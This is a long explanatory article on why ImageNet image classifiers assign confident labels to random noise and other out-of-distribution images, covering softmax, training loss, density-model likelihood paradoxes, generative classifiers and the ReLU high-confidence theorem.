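# Why image classifiers trained on ImageNet fail on noise and other images far from their training photos

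## What an ImageNet classifier is, and which images count as far from its training photos

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. An ImageNet classifier is a neural network trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, ranging from great white sharks to teapots. These networks do well on new photographs of the same sort. *MAPS* (2026) reports that AlexNet, from 2012, picks the correct class for 56.5 percent of the photos in ImageNet's validation set, compared with 76.1 percent for ResNet-50, a widely used design from 2015, and 84.1 percent for the newer ConvNeXt-Base. Random guessing would be correct 0.1 percent of the time.

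The same kind of network also returns the name of an object when the image is random noise, which looks like television static. Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, fed 1,000 such images to four ImageNet classifiers. Each network gave most of the images a single label, and no two networks favoured the same one. BN-Inception labelled 99.3 percent of them "chain mail", VGG-16 labelled 98.9 percent "doormat", and DenseNet-121 labelled 93.6 percent "prayer rug". ResNet-50 labelled 78.8 percent "window screen" and 13.7 percent "jean".

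Those percentages count images and don't measure how much probability a network gave its answer. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) tested another ImageNet classifier, Inception-v4, on 100 noise images. Its top label was "kite", with an average probability of only about 0.08. We therefore need to explain both why a network gives an object label to a picture that contains no object, and why the probability of that label is sometimes near 1 and sometimes very low. Both depend on the network's training data and on the arithmetic that turns pixels into a label.

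### The training photos

ImageNet holds about 14 million photos, sorted into 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Classifiers usually train on a subset, ImageNet-1K, which grew out of an annual contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They searched Flickr and other search engines for the name of each class, its synonyms, and translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish, then paid online workers to check whether each candidate photo showed the object. The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training photos, with 732 to 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

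As a result of this procedure, the images are photographs that people put on the web and that a search engine matched to a noun. The named object tends to be large. It fills 35.8 percent of the image area in the average class, compared with 24.1 percent in PASCAL VOC, an earlier and smaller collection. Each photo has exactly one label, even if it shows other things. The classes also cover subjects unevenly, with 120 for breeds of dog and none for boxing, static, or "something else".

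### From pixels to a label

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image, layer after layer. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family. A group of these networks won the 2015 ImageNet contest. The correct label was missing from the group's five top-ranked labels on 3.57 percent of test photos. One practised person estimated his own error rate on the same measure at about 5.1 percent. As an example, suppose ResNet-50 is given a photo of a teapot.

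Software first resizes the photo and cuts out a square of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 150,528 numbers. The first layer has 64 filters, each with a 7-by-7 grid of weights for each of the three colours, or 147 weights in all. The network lays a filter over one patch of the photo, multiplies each weight by the pixel value under it, and adds up the products. A large sum means that the patch resembles the filter's pattern, perhaps a dark edge with a certain tilt. The network then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole photo. This produces a map of 112 by 112 numbers for each filter, showing where its pattern occurs.

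The network next replaces every negative number with zero, using the ReLU function, max(0, t). Without a step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. Later layers slide their filters over the maps of earlier layers, so they respond to combinations of patterns over larger and larger regions. The maps shrink from 112 numbers on a side to 56, 28, 14 and then 7, while the number of maps grows to 2,048. The network averages each of the last maps to get a list of 2,048 numbers, called the feature vector, and uses only this list to compute everything that follows about the teapot.

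The final layer holds 2,048 weights for each of the 1,000 classes. For class *k* it multiplies the feature vector *f* by that class's weights, adds the products, and adds a constant:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot f + b_k$$

The result $z_k$ is the logit of the class, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

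A toy network with three classes might output logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives softmax probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability, here the first. Training adjusts all the network's weights in many small steps, each of which raises the softmax probability of the correct label on a batch of training photos.

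Researchers use "confidence" to mean the largest softmax probability that the network gives to any class. In the toy example it is 0.67. With 1,000 classes it can range from 0.001, when all classes tie, to just under 1. Confidence is sensitive to changes in the logits because softmax exponentiates them. In the toy example, raising the first logit from 2 to 4 while keeping the other two fixed increases confidence from 0.67 to 0.94.

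Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned against reading this number as the probability that the answer is right. Their classifier for handwritten digits made few mistakes on ordinary test digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 86 percent. The number still carries some information, since wrong answers tended to score lower than right ones. "Confidence" is best read as the name of a quantity the network computes, which may or may not measure certainty.

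### Two ways for an image to be unfamiliar

Statisticians treat the training photos as draws from a probability distribution, here the mix of pictures that ImageNet's collection procedure tends to yield. An image is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The accuracy figures above are all for in-distribution photos. They rely on what Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the closed-set assumption, that test images come from the training distribution. Nobody enforces this outside the laboratory. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies.

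An image can fall outside the training distribution because of a change in appearance or in content. Yang and colleagues write the distribution as P(X, Y), where X is the image and Y its label. A change in appearance, or covariate shift, alters P(X) because familiar objects look different. A change in content, or semantic shift, alters P(Y) as well, because the image shows something outside the list of classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a vision system that is shown familiar objects at night and one that is shown a bicycle when "bicycle" was not among its classes. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes the two shifts by whether the change preserves the label. A teapot in the dark is still a teapot, so one of the 1,000 classes is correct and the network should choose it. When a bicycle belongs to none of the classes, the network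 should decline to answer because every available label is wrong.

Papers differ on which images count as out-of-distribution (OOD). People who build OOD detectors, the programs meant to reject unfamiliar inputs, usually want to catch only changes of content. *COOkeD* (2025) states this convention: an image of a known object with altered appearance counts as in-distribution, since the classifier should be able to handle it. A badly blurred teapot is therefore in-distribution under this convention, but OOD under the broader definition, which goes by an image's source. The broader definition works better for explaining why networks fail, provided one also names the kind of change. Source can still mislead, since the 655 OOD images in the test set that *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) presents all come from ImageNet's own validation set.

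Researchers also sort OOD images into near and far. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of standard tests for detectors, near-OOD images differ from the training photos only in content, while far-OOD images also look obviously different. This distinction is easy to apply to a network trained on handwritten digits but hard to apply to ImageNet. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) acknowledges that ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so diverse that it is hard to tell from a label's meaning what is close to them. The two versions also treat iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photos, differently. The 2022 version left it out of the far group, which included close-up textures, handwritten digits and house numbers, but the 2023 version moved it in. The main evidence for the newer division is that detectors do much better on its far sets than on its near ones, so "near" and "far" are closer to a ranking by difficulty than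 to a measured distance.

### Four kinds of input

Reports that a network "fails on unfamiliar images" can refer to four different kinds of image, and results for one kind often do not hold for another.

White noise is the simplest kind of image far from the training photos. Each pixel value is drawn at random, independently of the others, so the image isn't tailored to any particular network. Menn and colleagues matched the mean and variance of their noise to those of ImageNet, so their images were not unusual in overall brightness or contrast. But their pixels had no relation to one another, and most of what a photograph shows depends on how its pixels relate.

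To make a fooling image, a search procedure keeps adjusting a picture's pixels until the network assigns it to a chosen class with high confidence, while the picture remains meaningless to people. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports confidence above 99.99 percent for images made this way. Noise and fooling images can look equally senseless to a person, but a random sample of noise shows how a network behaves on typical patternless input, while a fooling image shows that a meaningless input with a confident label exists and that a search can find it.

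Distorted photographs are ordinary ImageNet photos with added effects such as noise, blur or simulated weather. The usual test set is ImageNet-C, which *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) describes as 15 types of distortion at five levels of severity, or 75 combinations. The distortions change only the photo's appearance. The object is still in the picture and the correct label is still on the classifier's list, so failure means lower accuracy, which can be measured by counting wrong labels.

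Photographs of unknown objects are clean and often similar to ImageNet's own pictures, but they show something outside the 1,000 classes. *Cautious Deep Learning* tested Inception-v4 on the well-known photo of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston in 1965. Because boxing is not one of the classes, the model returned "volleyball" with a confidence of 0.38. Its top five guesses all related to sport and had a combined probability of 0.78. The answer is wrong, though much more sensible than labelling static "doormat".

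Test sets of this kind are hard to build because photos of unlisted objects often contain listed ones too. One common set, SSB-hard, has 49,000 images from 980 categories that are in the full ImageNet but not among the 1,000 classes. *In or Out?* (2023) estimates, from samples checked by hand, that 41.6 percent of SSB-hard images and 53.4 percent of images in its companion set, SSB-easy, contain an object from the 1,000 classes. The tests count a network as failing when it correctly names such an object with high confidence, so scores on these older sets make networks look worse than they are. The paper also introduces a replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images that people inspected one by one.

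Many pictures fall between these kinds. *Cautious Deep Learning* also tested Inception-v4 on 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock, which are neither noise nor photographs and were not made to deceive a network. The network gave seven of them a confidence above 0.5, with labels such as "spider web", "ant" and "poncho". Adversarial examples are different because the attacker starts from a normal photo and changes it so slightly that people still see the original object, while the network returns another label. In an example from *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), the network labels an altered photo of a school bus "ostrich".

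### Which networks the evidence concerns

Much of the research on these failures used convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. These are no longer the strongest vision systems. The main alternative is the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and computes the numbers for each patch using those for all the others. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.0 percent accuracy for a transformer trained on ImageNet-1K alone, just half a point more than the 85.5 percent of the best convolutional network in its comparison. More data probably matters more than the change of design. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.3 percent for a transformer trained using over 15 billion pairs of images and text from Facebook and Instagram, more than ten thousand times the number of photos in ImageNet-1K.

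For a model like that, different images count as far from the training photos. Fifteen billion social media posts surely include boxing matches and blurry teapots, though perhaps not much pure static. A result for ResNet-50 on unknown objects may not apply to the newer model, while a result on noise might, and only testing the newer model can settle this. Any report of a finding should therefore name the model it came from.

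## Why the classifier always names one of its classes

ResNet-50 labels an image with whichever of the 1,000 classes has the largest logit. Even if all the classes tied, the software would break the tie and return a label. No output stands for "nothing here", and the softmax probabilities sum to one, so any drop in the probability of "window screen" must raise the probability of "jean", "teapot" or another class. When Inception-v4 labelled static "kite", the label meant only that "kite" scored higher than the other classes.

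### Softmax keeps only the differences between logits

The logits themselves could in principle show that an image matches nothing, because all 1,000 of them can be low at once. Suppose a toy network with three classes gives a clear photo the logits 12, 11 and 10, and gives static the logits 2, 1 and 0. Every class has a much higher score for the photo. Softmax nevertheless returns 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 in both cases. Adding any constant *c* to all the logits multiplies the top and the bottom of the formula by the same factor, which cancels:

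$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

Logits of −98, −99 and −100 would give the same three probabilities, because only the gaps between logits matter. A class whose logit is one point higher than another's is 2.72 times as probable, however weak the evidence for both. Doubling the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) raises confidence from 0.67 to 0.87 because it doubles the gaps. High confidence therefore means that one class's logit is well above the others, which can happen even when the image matches that class poorly.

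### The training loss covers only the training photos

Training could still have taught the network to keep its logits close together on strange images. The standard procedure includes nothing that would do so. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write as an average over the training set:

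$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training photo, $y_i$ is its correct label, $p_{y_i}(x_i)$ is the softmax probability the network gives that label, and $N$ is the number of training photos. If the first class is correct in the toy network, logits of (2, 1, 0) give a loss of 0.41 and logits of (4, 1, 0) give a loss of 0.07. The loss reaches zero only when the correct class has a probability of exactly one, which no finite logits can produce. Training therefore tends to widen the gaps between logits even on photos the network already labels correctly.

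The training loss is a sum with one term for each training photo. Two networks could give identical outputs on all 1.28 million photos but differ on static, with one returning "doormat" at a confidence of 0.99 and the other giving every class 0.001. Their losses would be equal, so minimizing the loss does not favor the second network. New photos of teapots are missing from the sum too, but they resemble the training photos, so filters that work on the training photos mostly work on them. Static passes through the same filters and produces logits, but no term in the loss depends on those logits.

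The loss also doesn't constrain the overall level of the logits. It depends on the logits only through softmax, so adding the same constant to all of a photo's logits doesn't change it, and the constant can differ from photo to photo. Some OOD detectors use the raw logits to recover the information that softmax discards. The level may well be informative, but if so, that is a by-product of training rather than something the loss requires.

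The loss sets a target for other images only if someone adds one. Hein and colleagues do this with a second term, computed on noise images, that grows with the largest softmax probability and is lowest when all classes have equal probability. They also show that a network's design matters as much as its loss. A radial basis function network, whose outputs depend on the distance between the input and stored examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data, even after training with the ordinary loss. ReLU networks such as ResNet-50 have no built-in tendency to do this.

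### How far a class region extends

A network that labels every input divides the space of possible inputs into 1,000 regions, one for each class. ResNet-50 receives 150,528 pixel values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits. The training set provides correct labels for 1.28 million of them. Nearly all the others look like static, because picking an input at random is the same as picking each pixel value at random, independently of the rest. If VGG-16 classifies such inputs as it classified the noise images of Menn and colleagues, the "doormat" region fills almost its entire input space.

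A simpler case shows why the regions extend far beyond the training photos. Suppose a network sorts sharks from teapots using one number, with the training sharks near −1 and the training teapots near +1. A boundary at 0 separates them perfectly. With that boundary, an input at +50 also counts as a teapot, though no training teapot is near it. A second boundary at +2 would separate the teapots from such inputs, but it wouldn't lower the loss, since no training photo lies beyond it, and the network has no third label for inputs there.

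Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune gave this argument in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* to explain why classifiers labeled their fooling images with high confidence. They suggested that in a space with so many dimensions, a class's region may be far larger than the part the training photos occupy. An image deep inside the region could then get high confidence without resembling any photo of the class. This explains why such images exist, but it doesn't predict high confidence on ordinary static. Inception-v4's confidence of 0.08 for "kite" shows that a class can have a large region in which the classifier's confidence is low.

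### Learning the labels or learning the images

Nguyen and colleagues traced the problem to what the network learns. An ImageNet classifier is a discriminative model: it learns p(y|x), the probability of a label *y* given an image *x*. A generative model learns how the images themselves are distributed. If it covers both images and labels, it represents

$$p(x, y) = p(y \mid x)\, p(x)$$

The classifier computes only the first factor on the right, p(y|x). This is the chance that a picture shows a doormat, for example, given that it shows one of the 1,000 classes. The second factor, p(x), measures how likely such a picture is to turn up at all, and it should be tiny for static. A system that had both could discount a confident label whenever p(x) was low, and Nguyen and colleagues thought that such a system might be harder to fool. Christopher Bishop had already proposed filtering a network's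 inputs by density in 1994. Nguyen's team couldn't test the idea because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to images as large and varied as ImageNet's.

### Density models prefer house numbers to their own training photos

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, ran the test on small images. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers *z* and can turn the list back into the image. Training makes the lists follow a bell-shaped distribution whose formula is known. The density of an image then follows exactly:

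$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the density of the list. The second corrects for how much the network *f* stretches or squeezes the space around the image.

They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photos of ten classes such as dogs, horses and trucks. Then they measured the density Glow assigned to images from SVHN, a collection of house-number photos. They reported it in bits per dimension, the negative log-density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

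| Images given to Glow after training on CIFAR-10 | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| Uniform grey | 0.589 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 training photos | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 test photos | 3.464 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

The model assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers (SVHN) than to its own training photos. Their likelihood exceeded that of the test photos by 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values, or about 3,300 bits per picture. Histograms showed the whole set of SVHN images shifted towards high density, so a few odd pictures did not cause the gap.

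The hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues thus holds for static but fails for house numbers. A density threshold that lets CIFAR-10 photos through would easily stop noise, but it would also let through house numbers and blank grey squares. Many fooling images consist of smooth, repeated shapes, which are closer to the grey square than to static in this respect, so I would not rely on density to catch them.

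The same result appeared with other pairs of datasets. Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, gave handwritten digits 1.833 bits per dimension and new clothing pictures 2.958, where fewer bits mean higher density. Glow trained on a shrunken ImageNet gave higher density to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and, by a wide margin, SVHN than to ImageNet images. Two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, showed the same pattern. Averaging five Glow models barely changed the gap, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. The effect runs in only one direction, though, since Glow trained on SVHN's house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 photos lower density.

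### Why simple images get high density

Nalisnick and colleagues first looked for an explanation in brightness statistics. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less, so they say it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For a simplified Glow whose stretching term is the same for every image, they derived an approximate formula in which the collection with the smaller variance gets the higher density, whatever the model's weights. According to the formula, pulling an image's pixels towards mid-grey should raise its density, and they found that it did.

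A later experiment is strong evidence against variance as the main cause. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, added very faint noise to the SVHN images. This raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but an ordinary Glow model then assigned them lower density than the CIFAR-10 images. The noise had roughened the smooth surfaces that make a pixel easy to predict from its neighbours.

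That points to complexity. A density model is in effect a compression scheme, since it needs few bits to encode an image with high density. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) credits Serrà and colleagues with identifying complexity, measured by compressed file size, as the main confounder, and finds the same bias in a newer family of image generators. Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test photos by density and compared the ranking with one based on JPEG file size. The correlation was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.76 for a diffusion model, with smaller files getting higher density. So the bias toward simple pictures appears within a single collection, even without unfamiliar images.

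They also retrained models on only the lowest-density photo in the training set. Glow's new ranking of the test photos still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with its old one, though the retrained model had never been trained on a simple picture. For PixelCNN++, the correlation was only 0.13. Lu and colleagues don't claim to know why the preference is so persistent. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) offers a plausible partial explanation: local features such as edges and smooth patches are common to all images and dominate the density, so what the picture shows contributes little. An experiment in *Understanding the (un)interpretability of natural image distributions using generative models* (2019) fits this account. A pixel-level model of CIFAR gave high density to handwritten digits, but a model of the features inside a deep network gave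 them low density.

A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high density to house numbers but never generates anything like one, as *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) points out. Density is probability per unit of volume, so a region can have high density and still hold almost no probability if its volume is small enough. For example, a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions with a variance of one in each is densest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away, where there is far more volume. On this view, a detector should reject images whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is low. The same paper reports that results for one pair of image collections can vary drastically from model to model. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) instead estimates how many directions an image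 can vary in under the model, and accepts an image only if both this number and the density are high. These accounts explain how a model can assign high density to house numbers and never produce one, but they don't explain why simple pictures get the high density.

Researchers continue to propose fixes, and some make little use of the density itself. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) perturbs each image before measuring its density, and the perturbation is stronger the less the image resembles a bank of familiar images. Familiar images then get higher densities than unfamiliar ones again. The method still works when the flow receives only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that most of the information comes from the comparison with the bank.

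Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures, have the same weakness. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) reports results as AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that used a diffusion model's likelihood averaged 0.584 over 12 pairs of image collections. A common alternative is to add noise to an image and measure how well the model restores it. With a model trained on ImageNet photos shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, one such method scored 0.208 against SVHN, a collection of house-number photos. This is far worse than guessing, because the model restored the house numbers better than it restored ImageNet photos.

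Javid and colleagues show how this can happen even with an ideal denoiser. The difference in average restoration error between unfamiliar and familiar images is the sum of two terms. The first measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is never negative. The second measures how much harder the unfamiliar images are to denoise, so it is negative when they are easier, and if they are easy enough it outweighs the first. *DUO* adds a second measurement, the response of the model's intermediate layers to tiny changes in the input, and reaches 0.952 on the same ImageNet test. It averages 0.897 over the 12 pairs, against 0.838 for the best earlier method, but scores only 0.544 at telling celebrity faces from CIFAR-100 photos. Generative models evidently contain information about which images are unfamiliar, but p(x) alone is a poor way to extract it.

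### Classifiers built from image generators

Image generators have improved enormously since 2014, and researchers now turn them into classifiers. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the density of an image given its class, and applies Bayes' rule. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, give the formula:

$$p(y_i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y_i)\, p(y_i)}{\sum_j p(x \mid y_j)\, p(y_j)}$$

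With a diffusion model, the software adds noise to the picture, has the model predict that noise once for each class name, and chooses the class whose prediction has the smallest error.

The sum in the denominator runs over the known classes, so the probabilities again add up to one and the classifier must still choose one of those classes. The formula is a softmax whose logits are log p(x|y) + log p(y). If a strange image is a billion times less likely under every class, the factor of a billion cancels, just as the constant *c* did. The denominator is p(x), so dividing by it removes the information about how likely the image is overall. One could keep p(x) as a separate warning signal, but it would be the same kind of density that gave images of house numbers higher values than CIFAR-10 photos.

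These classifiers are now nearly as accurate as ordinary ones on familiar photos, but they need far more computation. On 100 ImageNet classes, Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 91.90 percent for ResNet-50 and 90.30 percent for a diffusion classifier that needed about 100,000 times as much computation per image. Their own classifier, which uses a generator that builds pictures from coarse to fine, reached 89.32 percent with about a ninetieth of the diffusion classifier's computation, still over a thousand times ResNet-50's.

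Learning the whole image seems to help when the background or another cue misleads ordinary training. A discriminative model can stop improving once an easy cue separates most of the training photos, while a generative model has to model the whole picture. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset where most land birds appear against land and most waterbirds against water. Their diffusion classifier was right 79.4 percent of the time on the group of photos it handled worst, compared with 32.2 percent for standard training on its own worst group.

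The advantage is inconsistent on ImageNet classes. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the diffusion classifier beat ResNet-50 on sketches, by 53.7 to 45.5 percent, but lost on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects in unusual poses and settings, by 29.4 to 34.7 percent. Chen and colleagues' own generative classifier scored only 34.0 percent on the sketches, so the benefit there probably comes from training on noisy pictures and not from learning p(x|y). *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that simulated snow and cartoon styling lowered a diffusion classifier's accuracy by 10.6 points on average, compared with 7 and 5 points for two discriminative transformers. Every image in these tests belonged to one of the classifier's classes, so the results don't show what a classifier should do with an image that belongs to none of them.

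## Why confidence can grow with distance from the training data

The training loss doesn't limit a network's logits on images unlike its training photos, but the network's design still affects them. Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying almost any input to a ReLU network, including static, by a large enough number brings the network's confidence arbitrarily close to 1. Their proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides input space into finitely many regions and computes a single weighted sum per class within each. An input that keeps growing in one direction eventually stays in one of these regions.

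### One weighted sum per region

A tiny network with one input *x* and two hidden units, max(0, *x* − 1) and max(0, 2 − *x*), shows where the regions come from. Its output is three times the first unit plus the second. Below *x* = 1, the first unit is off (its value is zero) and the output is 2 − *x*. Between 1 and 2, both units are on and the output is 2*x* − 1. Above 2, the second unit is off and the output is 3*x* − 3. The graph is three straight pieces joined end to end, and the last piece continues forever.

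ResNet-50 works the same way on a larger scale. For any given image, each ReLU is either on, and multiplies its input by one, or off, and multiplies it by zero. With that pattern fixed, every layer is a weighted sum plus a constant, and a chain of such layers collapses into one:

$$z = Vx + a$$

Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *z* is the list of logits, and *V* has one row of weights for each class. Mathematicians call a function of this form affine. The same *V* and *a* hold for every image that produces the same pattern of on and off ReLUs. Convolutions, average pooling, and skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, all fit the formula. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of a few neighbouring values, adds only finitely many cases. The first layer of ResNet-50 alone has 802,816 ReLU outputs, so the number of possible patterns is enormous but finite.

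Each region has flat sides, because a unit switches on or off where a weighted sum of the pixels crosses zero. The region is therefore the set of images that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Any such set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

### Why a ray ends up in one region

Multiplying any input *x* by a factor α that grows without limit moves it along a ray from the origin, the input whose values are all zero. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and return to it later. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them.

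The theorem has one condition, that no region's *V* contains two identical rows. Then for almost every *x* there is a class *k* with

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} p_k(\alpha x) = 1$$

To see why, write $v_j$ for the row of class *j* in the last region. The logit of that class is $\alpha\,(v_j \cdot x) + a_j$, which grows or shrinks at a steady rate as α increases. Let *k* be the class with the largest $v_j \cdot x$. Its softmax probability is

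$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_j)\cdot x \,+\, a_j - a_k}}$$

Every product $(v_k - v_j)\cdot x$ is positive, so each exponential shrinks to zero as α grows, and the probability of class $k$ approaches 1. The words "almost every" exclude inputs for which two classes tie exactly for the fastest growth. The condition on identical rows excludes pairs of classes whose logits differ by a constant throughout a region. If two such classes were in the lead, the probability would stay split between them however large α became. Hein and colleagues consider such pairs hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant.

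A two-class example shows how quickly confidence can grow. If the logits are 0.3*x* and 0.1*x*, the gap between them is 0.2*x*. Confidence in the first class is 0.55 at *x* = 1, 0.88 at *x* = 10, and 0.993 at *x* = 25, even though the input has not become more typical of that class. Constant terms only delay this result. If the second logit is 0.1*x* + 3, the classifier favors the second class at *x* = 1 with a confidence of 0.94, but the two classes tie at *x* = 15, and by *x* = 40 confidence in the first class is 0.993.

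The same calculation shows why some easy fixes don't work. Temperature scaling, a common way to soften overconfident networks, divides all logits by a constant *T*. With *T* = 10, confidence in the example still reaches 0.993, but at *x* = 250 instead of 25. Adding an ordinary "none of these" class doesn't guarantee a fix either, because its logit is another affine function and may well grow more slowly than the others.

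Averaging several networks changes the limit, but the average still levels off far from the training data. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) studied ensembles, which average separately trained networks, and dropout, which averages copies of one network with random units switched off. They proved, under a similar condition on *V*, that four common measures of uncertainty approach fixed values as the input moves away. For example, if three of five networks become certain of one class and two of another, the average probability of the first class stays at 0.6 however much farther the input moves. The proof needs only one input value to grow, which matters more for patient records, where a single measurement can be extreme, than for photos, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

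The argument so far shows only that the logits *eventually* follow straight lines. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that in a simple case, a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, the output quickly becomes linear along any direction from the origin once the input leaves the range of the training data.

### Multiplying noise until the network is confident

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem on networks trained on four collections of small images. They generated 10,000 inputs of uniform noise, multiplied each by a growing factor, and recorded the smallest factor at which the network's confidence reached 99.9 percent. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because some values exceeded the maximum brightness. In a second test, they forced the values back into the valid range and counted how many images the network still classified with more than 95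 percent confidence.

| Training images | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | Share above 95% confidence after the return to the valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The first column of numbers is what the theorem predicts, and the factors are small enough to matter in practice. The second column is more surprising because the theorem doesn't cover valid images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the factor is 8.1, every value above about 0.12 ends up at the maximum. That is about 88 percent of them, so a typical image in the CIFAR-10 test was mostly white with scattered darker or coloured specks, unlike ordinary static. The test shows that a crude procedure can find meaningless images within the valid range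 that get high confidence, but not that a random sample of noise does.

Training a network to give low confidence on noise can nearly eliminate high confidence on one kind of valid image, but high confidence far from the training data remains, as the theorem implies. When the team trained the CIFAR-100 network this way, the median factor stayed at 9.9, but the share of valid images with confidence above 95 percent fell from 99.8 percent to zero. For CIFAR-10, the same training raised the factor to 45.3 and lowered the share to 3.4 percent.

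### Where the theorem does not apply

Hein and colleagues note that the theorem needs an unlimited input space, whereas pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Multiplying a photo with one fully white pixel by any number above 1 takes it out of the valid range. A noise image with 3,072 random values almost certainly has one within a hundredth of the maximum, so its ray leaves the range almost at once. Within the range, the ray may still be crossing one region after another, and confidence can rise or fall. Inception-v4's confidence of about 0.08 on static therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

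"Far from the training data" also has a narrow meaning in this theorem, which concerns inputs with very large values, whatever they depict. A training photo of a teapot is far away in this sense if its pixel values are multiplied by 1,000, while a clean photo of a boxing match is not, even though boxing isn't one of the classes. The theorem explains why a ReLU network doesn't generally become uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, but it can't explain why the network mislabels a particular photo.

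A network's design can also break the theorem's assumptions. Classic convolutional networks mostly satisfy them. ResNet-50, for example, uses batch normalization, which rescales values using averages collected during training. Those averages are fixed after training, so the step is affine and the theorem still holds. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt instead use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the values computed for a single image and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling a very large input doubles both the values and their standard deviation, so the result barely changes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that the logits after such a layer stay bounded, so confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 1.

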